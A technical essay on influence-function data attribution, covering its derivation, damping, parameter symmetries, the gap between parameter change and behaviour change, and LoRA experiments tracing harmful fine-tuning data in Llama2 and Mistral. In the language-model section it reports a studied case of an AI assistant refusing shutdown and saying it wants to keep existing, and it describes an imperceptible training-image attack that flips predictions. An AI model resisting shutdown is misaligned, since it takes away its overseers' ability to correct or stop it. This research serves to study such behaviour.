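# Parameter change and behaviour change in influence-based data attribution for neural networks

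## Influence scores, retraining and model behaviour

Training data attribution assigns each training example a score for its effect on a trained model. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its errors on a large set of examples are small. All the examples affect the same parameters, and the trained network contains no record of what each one changed. Attribution scores are used to estimate these effects afterwards, for instance to find the mislabelled images that led to a wrong classification, or the documents that led a language model to behave in an unwanted way.

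In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple classifier on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only three of the 24 children under ten had returned. Before training, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the data by deleting 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misjudged many of the children in the test set. The cause was hard to identify from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang scored every training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

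Those scores came from an influence function, which is a first-order estimate of how the parameters, or a quantity computed from them, respond to a small change in one example's training weight. The calculation predicts how the parameters would move, and then how that move would change some number, such as the error on a test case. People who use the scores usually care about what the model does. They disagree about whether a predicted change in parameters or error is a sound stand-in for a change in behaviour, and much of the disagreement depends on terms that are easy to confuse.

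### Retraining and what it measures

The direct way to find out what an example contributed is to remove it, train again and measure what changed. This is leave-one-out retraining. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters trained on all $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters trained without the example $z$, and $m$ for a function that turns parameters into a number. The effect of removing $z$ is

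$$m(\hat\theta_{-z}) - m(\hat\theta).$$

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as the same difference with the sign reversed, so readers need to check each paper's sign convention. They also point out that the definition treats training as deterministic, with a given dataset always producing the same parameters, whereas in practice two runs on identical data generally produce different models.

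The measured quantity is the number that $m$ returns. It is most often the loss on one test example, where loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. A language model's loss on a passage is small when the model assigns high probability to the passage's actual words. Behaviour is what the model does when someone uses it, such as the answer it gives, the text it generates or how often it refuses a request.

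Much of the literature uses "behaviour" for both. *Under the Influence* (2026) introduces a differentiable function of the parameters that captures "the model behaviour of interest" and then, like most earlier work, takes it to be the loss on a single query. *Concept Influence* (2026) also requires the behaviour of interest to be differentiable. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses the term more carefully. It calls the change in test loss the natural target for "a loss-based notion of behaviour", and suggests comparing the two models' outputs directly when the test case has no label. Differentiability is required because the influence formula needs a gradient. A refusal has no useful gradient because it stays the same under small parameter changes until it flips.

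Leave-one-out retraining requires one full training run per example. Even one extra run may be impractical for a large language model, so researchers look for an estimate that needs only the model they already have.

### Where the estimate came from

Statisticians had tools for measuring influence long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator to describe how the estimator responds to small disturbances in the data.

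Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured the influence of a data point by the effect of actually deleting it. Cook's measure is the distance between the coefficients fitted with and without the point, relative to the uncertainty of the fit. It combines how badly the point fits with how much leverage its position gives it. In a regression of employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, the worst-fitting year was 1956, but removing 1951 moved the coefficients most.

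Cook's paper already distinguishes a change in the parameters from a change in what the analyst wants to know. Cook remarks that the coefficients may not be of interest, and he gives a second measure for the shift in the prediction at any chosen input. With $p$ coefficients, the squared shift in the prediction at any input, divided by that prediction's estimated variance, is at most $p$ times the coefficient measure. In linear regression, a negligible change in the coefficients therefore guarantees a negligible change in every prediction. The converse does not hold, because the formula relating the two measures contains a correlation that can be zero, so a large change in the coefficients can leave the prediction at a particular input unchanged.

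Most of this early work concerned small datasets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg that used 24 observations and ten parameters. They credit the formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Their own contribution was to bring the method into modern machine learning and make it computationally practical there.

### The influence function

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$, and let

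$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

be the average training loss. Training finds the $\hat\theta$ that minimises $R$, and at a minimum the gradient is zero: $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$.

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new optimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient of this altered objective is zero there:

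$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The term still multiplied by $\epsilon$ vanishes, which leaves

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving gives the influence on the parameters:

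$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing it amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The predicted parameter change is therefore $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

A list of predicted changes to millions of parameters is hard to interpret, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) observe in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, so it is common to go one step further. The chain rule converts the parameter change into a change in any differentiable measured quantity. For the loss on a test example,

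$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

and multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in test loss when $z$ goes. A positive result means that removal would raise the test loss, so the example was helping.

The influence score combines three factors. The training gradient is large for examples that the model still fits badly, which is why outliers can dominate. The inverse Hessian, in Koh and Liang's reading, measures the "resistance" of the other training points, because the parameters move less in directions that would raise the loss on those points more. The test gradient isolates the part of the movement that affects the loss on this test example, so a predicted parameter change at right angles to it scores zero, however large the change is.

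The amount of computation depends on the order of multiplication. Koh and Liang approximated $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once per test point, without writing out the Hessian, and then needed only one dot product per training example. Grosse and colleagues replaced the curvature matrix with a factored approximation called EK-FAC and applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

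### Assumptions and damping

The derivation rests on conditions that the simple classifier in the hospital case can meet and a large network generally cannot.

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so "the parameters trained without $z$" refers to exactly one set of parameters. Networks with more parameters than the data can determine have many equally good optima. The loss may then be flat in some directions, in which case the Hessian has no inverse.

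The derivation also assumes that training has converged, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, but practitioners usually stop early to save money or avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues. The Hessian may still be invertible there, but as Grosse and colleagues note, it is no longer obvious what the formula means.

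The change must also be small. The formula takes the derivative at $\epsilon=0$ and extrapolates linearly to $\epsilon=-1/n$, which is a tiny step when there are a million examples. The estimate can be inaccurate for the removal of a large group, because it adds up the first-order estimates for single examples, and the true effects of removing them together may not add up that way. Koh and Liang left such larger changes as an open question.

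Damping is the usual fix when the Hessian $H$ is not invertible or has negative eigenvalues. It replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. This adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. If $\lambda$ is large enough to make all the curvatures positive, the inverse exists and the altered problem has a single minimum. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small image network that had not converged, and found that predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated well. Many later authors also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which measures how far a parameter change moves the network's outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues under the usual loss functions, so adding any positive $\lambda$ makes it invertible.

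Damping changes the influence estimate much more in directions of low curvature than in directions of high curvature. Where the curvature is 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, and damping of 0.01 cuts that to about 91. Where the curvature is 10, the multiplier hardly changes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$, on distance from the trained parameters. A damped estimate therefore approximates what would happen if this penalty kept the parameters near their trained values, but ordinary retraining doesn't include the penalty.

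Recent papers describe what influence functions estimate in two ways. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar learning, states that the estimates approximate leave-one-out retraining for a strictly convex loss at its minimum, but that for neural networks they approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF gives the parameters reached by raising the loss on one example while staying close to the trained model's predictions and parameters.

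### From data weight to behaviour

Put together, the reasoning behind an influence score is a chain:

weight of a training example → parameters → measured quantity → behaviour

The influence formula estimates how changing a training example's weight changes the model's parameters and, through them, a measured quantity such as the loss. Leave-one-out retraining measures the same effects directly by training the model again without the example. The two can disagree about the parameters, the loss or both. How well the estimate matches retraining depends on the quality of the curvature approximation, early stopping, damping, the size of the removal and randomness between training runs.

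The last link, from change in loss to change in behaviour, lies outside the formula. Someone with unlimited computing power could retrain for every example and know every change in loss exactly, but would still not know whether those changes match changes in behaviour. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a related lesson from recent work, that one should separate the target of attribution from the approximation used to estimate it. A method can estimate its target accurately even when that target is wrong for the purpose.

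Changing training data according to a score based on loss can sometimes change a model's behaviour. Koh and Liang used a variant of their formula, for altering a training image instead of removing it, to attack a network that classified images as dogs or fish. They chose alterations too small to see that would raise the loss on a chosen test image, then retrained the network and checked its prediction. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the network had originally classified correctly, and changing ten flipped all but one. The conditions were favourable, though, because Koh and Liang retrained only the network's top layer, which makes the problem equivalent to logistic regression, and there were only two possible answers.

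The gap between influence scores and model behaviour is wider for language models. Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which an AI assistant is asked whether it consents to being shut down, declines, and says it wants to continue existing. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the same research, describes the top-scoring passages as those the algorithm estimates would most increase the probability of that particular response. Readers are likely to be more interested in the general tendency to object to shutdown, which could be expressed in many ways. The assistant had also been fine-tuned (trained further after its initial training on general text), whereas the influence calculations used models with only the initial training. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and state that they did not address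 how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions score examples by changes in parameters, and that such changes "do not necessarily correlate with changes in LLM behavior". They base this partly on a comparison of fine-tuned models. If they are right, even a perfect estimate of the parameter change could point to the wrong training examples.

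### A worked example

An average is the smallest model that has all the links. For the training values 1, 2 and 6, a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-z)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta=3$. This optimum is unique, training reaches it exactly, and the loss is quadratic with curvature $H=1$. The only unmet condition is that each example be a small share of the data, since each is a third of it.

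The gradient of the loss on an example is $\theta-z$. For the value 6 the gradient is $-3$, so the predicted parameter change on removal is $\frac{1}{3}\times(-3)=-1$, which gives an estimate of 2. The actual mean of the remaining values, 1 and 2, is 1.5. For the value 1 the gradient is 2, so the estimate is $3+\frac{2}{3}$, or about 3.67, while the actual mean of 2 and 6 is 4.

Suppose the measured quantity is the loss on a test value of 4, and the model's behaviour is to answer "high" when $\theta$ is above 2.5 and "low" otherwise.

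| Value removed | θ by influence estimate | θ after retraining | Test loss after retraining | Answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3 | 0.5 | high |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.125 | low |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | 0.125 | high |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | 0 | high |

Each estimate in the table has the same sign as the change found by retraining, but is only two thirds of its size. For a mean of $n$ values the fraction is always $(n-1)/n$, so with a thousand values the estimate would be too small by a tenth of a percent. Estimates for groups are less accurate. Removing 1 and 2 together leaves a mean of 6, while adding their separate estimates gives 4. The chain rule adds another error because it treats the curved test loss as a straight line. It predicts that removing 6 will raise the test loss by 1, when the true rise is 2.625. For removing 1, it predicts a fall of about 0.67 from a starting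 loss of 0.5, which would make the loss negative.

Behaviour follows a different pattern. Removing 6 changes the answer from "high" to "low", while removing 1 leaves it at "high" even though the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0. More accurate estimates would not change this, because the retraining figures are exact.

Whether an error in the estimate changes the answer depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2.5, the estimate of 2 for removing 6 is wrong by half a unit but still gives the right answer, "low". With a cut-off of 1.75, the same estimate gives "high", while retraining gives "low". Heavy damping can also lead to a wrong answer. With $\lambda=2$, far more than this example needs, the estimate for removing 6 becomes 2.67, which is above the original cut-off of 2.5 and wrongly implies that the answer stays "high".

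The size of the parameter change also doesn't determine whether the model's answer changes. If the cut-off is moved to 3.2, the trained model's answer is "low". Removing 6 then shifts $\theta$ by 1.5, the largest change in the table, but the answer stays "low". Removing 2 shifts $\theta$ by 0.5, the smallest change, and the answer becomes "high".

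## Mathematical analysis: when a change in parameters changes the output

The averaging model had a single parameter, which could only increase or decrease. A network has millions or billions of parameters, so a change in them has a direction as well as a length. Two changes of equal length can affect the outputs very differently, and some very long changes have no effect at all. This is the simplest mathematical support for Li and colleagues' view that parameter changes need not track a model's behaviour. It is a weaker objection to influence scores on a loss, because these take direction into account.

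### Length and direction

Write $f(\theta,x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, for now a single number such as the score a classifier gives to one answer, and $\Delta$ for a change in the parameters. When $\Delta$ is small,

$$f(\theta+\Delta,x)-f(\theta,x)\approx\nabla f^{\top}\Delta=\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and $\varphi$ is the angle between that gradient and $\Delta$. The length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ sets only an upper limit on the effect. As with an influence score on a loss, a change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect. Another input has another gradient, so the same $\Delta$ can leave one output alone and change the next.

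Li and colleagues write that a larger influence means a larger change of parameters, which is true only when the direction is the same. The length of the parameter change still strongly affects the rankings. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) point out in *RelatIF* that an outlier with a very long parameter change tends to score highly for many unrelated test cases, because a long vector has a sizeable projection onto most gradients. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different training images filled the 50,000 places. When they divided each score by a measure of how much the training image changed the model overall, the number rose to about 26,430.

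Barshan and colleagues also removed the top-scoring examples from a logistic regression on handwritten digits and retrained it. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence changed the parameters by 0.039 on average and the training losses by 0.879 (root mean square). Both changes were about a tenth as large when the examples were chosen by the relative scores. At least in this convex model, larger parameter changes came with larger changes in loss across the dataset.

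### A network with two parameters

The smallest network in which the length of a parameter change does not determine its effect on the output is $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(bx)$, where $\mathrm{relu}(t)$ is $t$ for positive $t$ and zero otherwise. At $a=b=1$ and $x=1$, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(1,1)$.

| New (a, b) | Step | Length of step | First-order estimate | Actual change in output |
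|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0 | −0.01 |
| (10, 0.1) | (9, −0.9) | 9.05 | 8.1 | 0 |

When $b$ is positive, $f(x)=ab\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, so the output depends on the parameters only through the product $ab$. The move to $(10,0.1)$ is 64 times as long as the other two, but it keeps the product at 1 and so changes no output. The exact change in the product is $\Delta a+\Delta b+\Delta a\,\Delta b$. The first-order estimate omits the last term, which is only $\pm0.01$ for the short moves but $-8.1$ for this one, so the estimate is 8.1 when the true change is 0.

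The factor of 10 is arbitrary. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that the ratio of parameter distance to output distance has no upper limit in ReLU networks.

Networks with nearby parameters have nearby outputs, but the bound on the difference can be too loose to be useful. Gonon and colleagues quote an earlier bound for a fully connected network with $L$ layers of width at most $W$, weight matrices of norm at most $R$ and inputs no larger than 1. The output changes by at most $(W+1)WL^2R^{L-1}$ times the largest change in any one parameter. For ten layers of width 100 and $R=2$, that factor is about 500 million.

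Their own bound replaces parameter distance with a distance between the products of weights along each path through the network. In the two-parameter example, this distance is the change in $ab$, which matches the last column of the table apart from sign. The bound requires that no parameter change sign, because moving from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ keeps the product at 1 but lowers the output at $x=1$ from 1 to 0. The theorem covers many image networks but excludes attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words.

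### Symmetries and flat directions

The move to $(10,0.1)$ is an example of a rescaling symmetry. In any ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the neuron has a bias, the bias scales with the incoming weights, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) writes out for a two-layer network. Hidden units can also be swapped, a symmetry that *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) lists alongside rescaling. For example, swapping two units with $(a,b)$ equal to $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$ moves the parameter vector from $(1,1,2,3)$ to $(2,3,1,1)$, a distance of about 3.2, but the network still computes the same sum.

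Language models also have symmetries. Attention scores depend on a product of "query" and "key" weights, so multiplying one by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the scores unchanged. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applied rescalings of this kind to trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the attention heads again by scores based on the size of raw gradients. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. Kim did not test influence functions, whose curvature term can cancel such rescalings.

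The result is also relevant to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues used. LoRA adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only $B$ and $A$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged. The distance between two LoRA models therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of factors if it is computed from $B$ and $A$ separately, but not if it is computed from $BA$.

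How much these symmetries matter in practice depends on how far training moves the parameters along them. In the eight public models that Kim examined, balancing the paired attention weights required scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Ordinary training had left these weights fairly well balanced, since the factors are much closer to 1 than the factor of 10 in the toy network.

A rescaling symmetry gives a curve of parameter settings along which the function is constant. The direction of that curve at the trained parameters is a flat direction, meaning that moving along it changes no output to first order. For some flat directions, moving any distance in a straight line leaves the output exactly the same. For example, adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's final weight matrix shifts all its scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax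 function computes from them. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) uses this direction to show that some measures of flatness depend on more than the function.

Overparametrised networks, which have more parameters than their training data can determine, have another kind of flat direction, along which a parameter change leaves the training loss unchanged but can change the output on other inputs. Suppose the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is trained only on inputs with $x_2=0$. Its training loss does not depend on $w_2$, but changing $w_2$ changes the output on any new input where $x_2$ is not zero.

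### Measuring a parameter change by its effect on outputs

The Gauss-Newton matrix gives a way to measure a parameter change that ignores flat directions. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on training input $x_i$ with respect to the parameters, so that $J_i\Delta$ is the first-order change in those outputs. In the form that Bae and colleagues use,

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i,$$

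where $H_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a single output and the loss $\frac12(f-t)^2$ with target $t$, $H_i$ is 1 and

$$\Delta^{\top}G\,\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i\Delta)^2,$$

the mean squared change in output over the training set. With the usual loss for classifiers and language models, $\frac12\Delta^{\top}G\Delta$ approximates the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

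For the two-parameter network with $x=1$ as its only training input, $G$ is a $2\times2$ matrix of ones. The square root of $\Delta^{\top}G\Delta$ is 0.2 for the step $(0.1,0.1)$ and zero for $(0.1,-0.1)$. Both values match the true output distances to first order. For the long step it is 8.1, but the true output distance is zero, because $G$ is a local measure and is unreliable far from the current parameters. $G$ also averages over training inputs only, so it misses any effect confined to other inputs, such as the effect of $w_2$ in the linear model above.

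Barshan and colleagues define two relative scores. One divides the influence score by the length of the parameter change, and the other divides it by the size of that change under the Fisher matrix, which equals $G$ for the usual losses. The choice matters because the length depends on how the model is parameterized.

### Coordinates and damping

Suppose someone describes the same model with new parameters $\psi=A\theta$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. By the transformation rules that Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, set out, each gradient $g$ becomes $A^{-\top}g$ and the Hessian $H$ becomes $A^{-\top}HA^{-1}$. For a test gradient $g_t$ and a training gradient $g_z$, the core of the influence score is then

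$$(A^{-\top}g_t)^{\top}\,(A^{-\top}HA^{-1})^{-1}\,(A^{-\top}g_z)=g_t^{\top}A^{-1}\,AH^{-1}A^{\top}\,A^{-\top}g_z=g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

Every $A$ cancels, so the undamped score on a loss is the same in both descriptions. The same algebra works with $G$ in place of $H$, provided that $G$ is invertible. The length of the predicted parameter change can change, however, because it goes from $\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$ to $\lVert AH^{-1}g_z\rVert$.

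Damping breaks the cancellation. In the new coordinates the damped matrix is

$$A^{-\top}HA^{-1}+\lambda I=A^{-\top}\left(H+\lambda A^{\top}A\right)A^{-1},$$

which amounts to adding $\lambda A^{\top}A$ instead of $\lambda I$ in the old ones. The two agree for every $H$ only if $A^{\top}A=I$, that is, if $A$ merely rotates, reflects or reorders the parameters.

With damping, changing a feature's units can reverse the ranking of training examples even though every prediction stays the same. For example, a linear model with two features might have $H$ equal to the identity, a test gradient of $(1,1)$, and two training examples with gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Leaving out signs and the factor $1/n$, their scores are 3 and 2 without damping, and 2.97 and 1.98 with damping of 0.01. Recording the first feature in centimetres instead of millimetres makes its coefficient ten times larger, the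 matching gradient entries ten times smaller and the matching curvature 100 times smaller. The undamped scores are still 3 and 2, but the first damped score falls to $0.1\times0.3/(0.01+0.01)=1.5$, below the second example's 1.98.

The two-parameter network behaves similarly. If $x=1$ is the only training input and the training error is one, the damped score for that input's effect on the network's output at $x=1$ is $\lVert J\rVert^2/(\lVert J\rVert^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the score is 0.67 at parameters $(1,1)$ and 0.99 at $(10,0.1)$, even though the two networks give the same output on every input.

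Kristiadi and colleagues explain that the undamped Fisher matrix measures distance between the model's predictions. Adding $\lambda I$ breaks this interpretation because the damped matrix measures $\Delta^{\top}G\Delta+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which mixes output distance with the Euclidean length of the parameter change. Scores would be consistent again if one converted the damping term along with everything else, but one would still have to choose the starting coordinates.

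Gradient descent depends on coordinates, so coordinate dependence is not purely a defect if the aim is to predict retraining. Kim shows that rescaling a pair of factors changes how far one training step moves their product. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) finds that limited training acts much like damping. Where the curvature $\sigma$ is high, training multiplies a gradient by about $1/\sigma$, as the influence formula does, but where $\sigma$ is low, the multiplier levels off at the learning rate times the number of steps. A damped score in the coordinates used for training may therefore predict a short retraining run better than an undamped score.

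### What inverting the curvature does to flat directions

Let $v_k$ be the directions in which $G$ acts separately (its eigenvectors) and $\sigma_k$ the curvature in each. The undamped score on a measured quantity $m$ is then, up to sign and scale,

$$\sum_k\frac{(v_k^{\top}\nabla m)\,(v_k^{\top}\nabla L)}{\sigma_k}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_k$ shortens the predicted step in directions where moving would sharply raise the loss on the other training points, as Koh and Liang noted, and lengthens it in directions where the training outputs hardly change.

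In an exactly flat direction, $\sigma_k$ is zero, so the calculation requires either damping or the pseudoinverse, which leaves out such directions. For a training example, both methods give the same result in an exactly flat direction of $G$. If moving along $v_k$ changes none of the training predictions to first order, it doesn't change the loss on that example to first order either. Then $v_k^{\top}\nabla L$ is zero, and the predicted parameter change has no component along $v_k$.

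Training can still move the parameters along the Hessian's flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight, taken through every step of training. They prove that, under conditions that include convergence to a local minimum, this derivative approaches the pseudoinverse version of the influence function plus a component in the flat directions. That component depends on the path of training and may never converge. In their test, a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the gradient of the measured quantity lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the component hardly affected the predictions. They did not establish that this holds for language models.

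Nearly flat directions matter more than exactly flat ones. An example's gradient tends to be small in directions where the outputs respond weakly. Suppose the gradient is 10 in a direction with curvature 100, and 0.1 in a direction with curvature 0.01. Dividing gradient by curvature gives steps of 0.1 and 10. For squared error, the root-mean-square change in output is the step times $\sqrt{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature, so it is 1 in both directions. The nearly flat direction therefore accounts for almost all the length of the parameter change but only half of the mean squared change in output.

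Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested whether influence scores need these low-curvature directions. For small networks trained on images of digits and clothing, they computed influence scores from only the directions above a given curvature. They compared the scores with retraining using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual values of the measured quantity across models retrained on random subsets of the data. Restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. Low curvature is therefore no reason to discard a direction, at least when the measured quantity is the margin by which the correct class leads, as it was in these experiments.

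Wang and colleagues also show that a common way of computing the inverse can suppress these directions by accident. The method sums a long series, and stopping after $J$ terms with step size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of 0.01, stopping after 1,000 terms adds damping of about 0.1, which is 100 times a curvature of 0.001.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many parameter settings near the trained ones and compute the covariance between the loss on a training example and the measured quantity. This also captures some effects of curvature that a first-order estimate misses. But the method keeps the samples nearby by penalising squared distance from the trained parameters, and to leading order its score equals the damped influence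 score, so the score still depends on the choice of coordinates.

### When the first-order step is accurate

For a smooth network, the error in the first-order estimate of an output is about $\frac12\Delta^{\top}(\nabla^2f)\Delta$. This error grows with the square of the step length, so the estimate is good when the step is short compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. The estimate is poor when the first-order term is close to zero, as for the step $(0.1,-0.1)$, where the whole change of $-0.01$ comes from the second-order term. In networks with ReLU units, the gradient can also change abruptly when a unit switches on or off. At $a=1$ and $b=0.01$, the first-order estimate is that lowering $b$ by 0.05 reduces the output at $x=1$ by 0.05, but the unit switches off and the output falls by only 0.01.

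Inserting the predicted parameters into the model and evaluating the measured quantity directly avoids the chain-rule error seen in the averaging example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) compares this method with the usual estimate in logistic regression and finds very little difference. This result is reassuring for simple models but does not test whether the approximation holds in a deep network.

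The first-order approximation can become more accurate as a network gets wider. A wider network can be built by adding the outputs of $m$ copies of the two-parameter unit and dividing by $\sqrt m$, a usual scaling in the theory of wide networks. If every weight starts at 1 and increases by $0.1/\sqrt m$, the parameter step has length 0.14 and the first-order change in the output at $x=1$ is 0.2, whatever the width. The second-order part is $0.01/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for one unit, 0.001 for 100 and 0.0001 for 10,000. It shrinks because each unit's weights move less, so the unit's gradient changes less. This benefit depends on spreading the step over many units. If the whole step is in one unit's weights, the second-order part is the same fraction of the effect at any width. In a small image classifier, Bae and colleagues found that the error from linearisation fell with width but rose sharply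 as they removed more of the training data.

Predicting a model's answer can take more than an accurate estimate of the output change. In the averaging example, the answer also depended on the cut-off. If a model instead picks the option with the highest score, its choice stays the same as long as every score changes by less than half of the winner's lead over the runner-up. When a language model generates text, changing one word also changes the input for every later word, and the derivative of the original response's loss does not include this effect.

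The algebra also does not determine the angle between the parameter changes that real examples cause and the gradients of the outputs that people care about. If the directions were random, the cosine would typically be about $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ parameters, or 0.00003 for a billion, and even a large change would have little effect on any given output. Training instead follows gradients that reduce the loss on training examples, and these may be closely aligned with the gradient for a similar question and nearly perpendicular to the gradient for an unrelated one. Finding out how often each case occurs in a fine-tuned language model requires measuring both its parameters and its answers.

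## Comparing fine-tuned language models: parameter distance and safety behaviour

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two open chat models with about seven billion parameters each, on harmless data, harmful data and mixtures of the two. For Llama2, they compared how far the parameters had moved with how often the model complied with harmful requests. They used this comparison, a small table near the end of the paper, to explain their earlier result that influence scores mostly failed to find the expected training examples. The paper first circulated in 2024 and appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025.

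### Searching for the responsible examples

Li and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to those weights. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026, *Not How Many, But Which*). Li and colleagues used a rank of 4 and adapted the query and value weights of the attention layers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 4 means training 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

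They compared four ways of scoring training examples. The plain gradient product multiplies the training gradient by the test gradient and ignores curvature. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian with a series, for which they used ten terms. DataInf inverts a damped curvature matrix for each training example and then averages the inverses. Representation similarity (RepSim) compares final-layer activations at the last token and uses no gradients.

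The training data for the first task contained 20 harmful examples and 20, 60 or 230 benign ones (the paper's text gives 120 and 240 instead of 60 and 230). For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, a method was correct if the training example it ranked highest was harmful.

| Method | Llama2, 50% harmful | Llama2, 25% harmful | Llama2, 8% harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
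| Gradient product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

The figures of 0.1% and 0.3% are far below the 8% or so expected by chance, so something was pushing benign examples to the top. Further down the rankings, the same methods did slightly better than chance, with 13 to 14% of the harmful examples in the top 20. Both results would occur if a few benign examples with very large gradients ranked first for almost every query.

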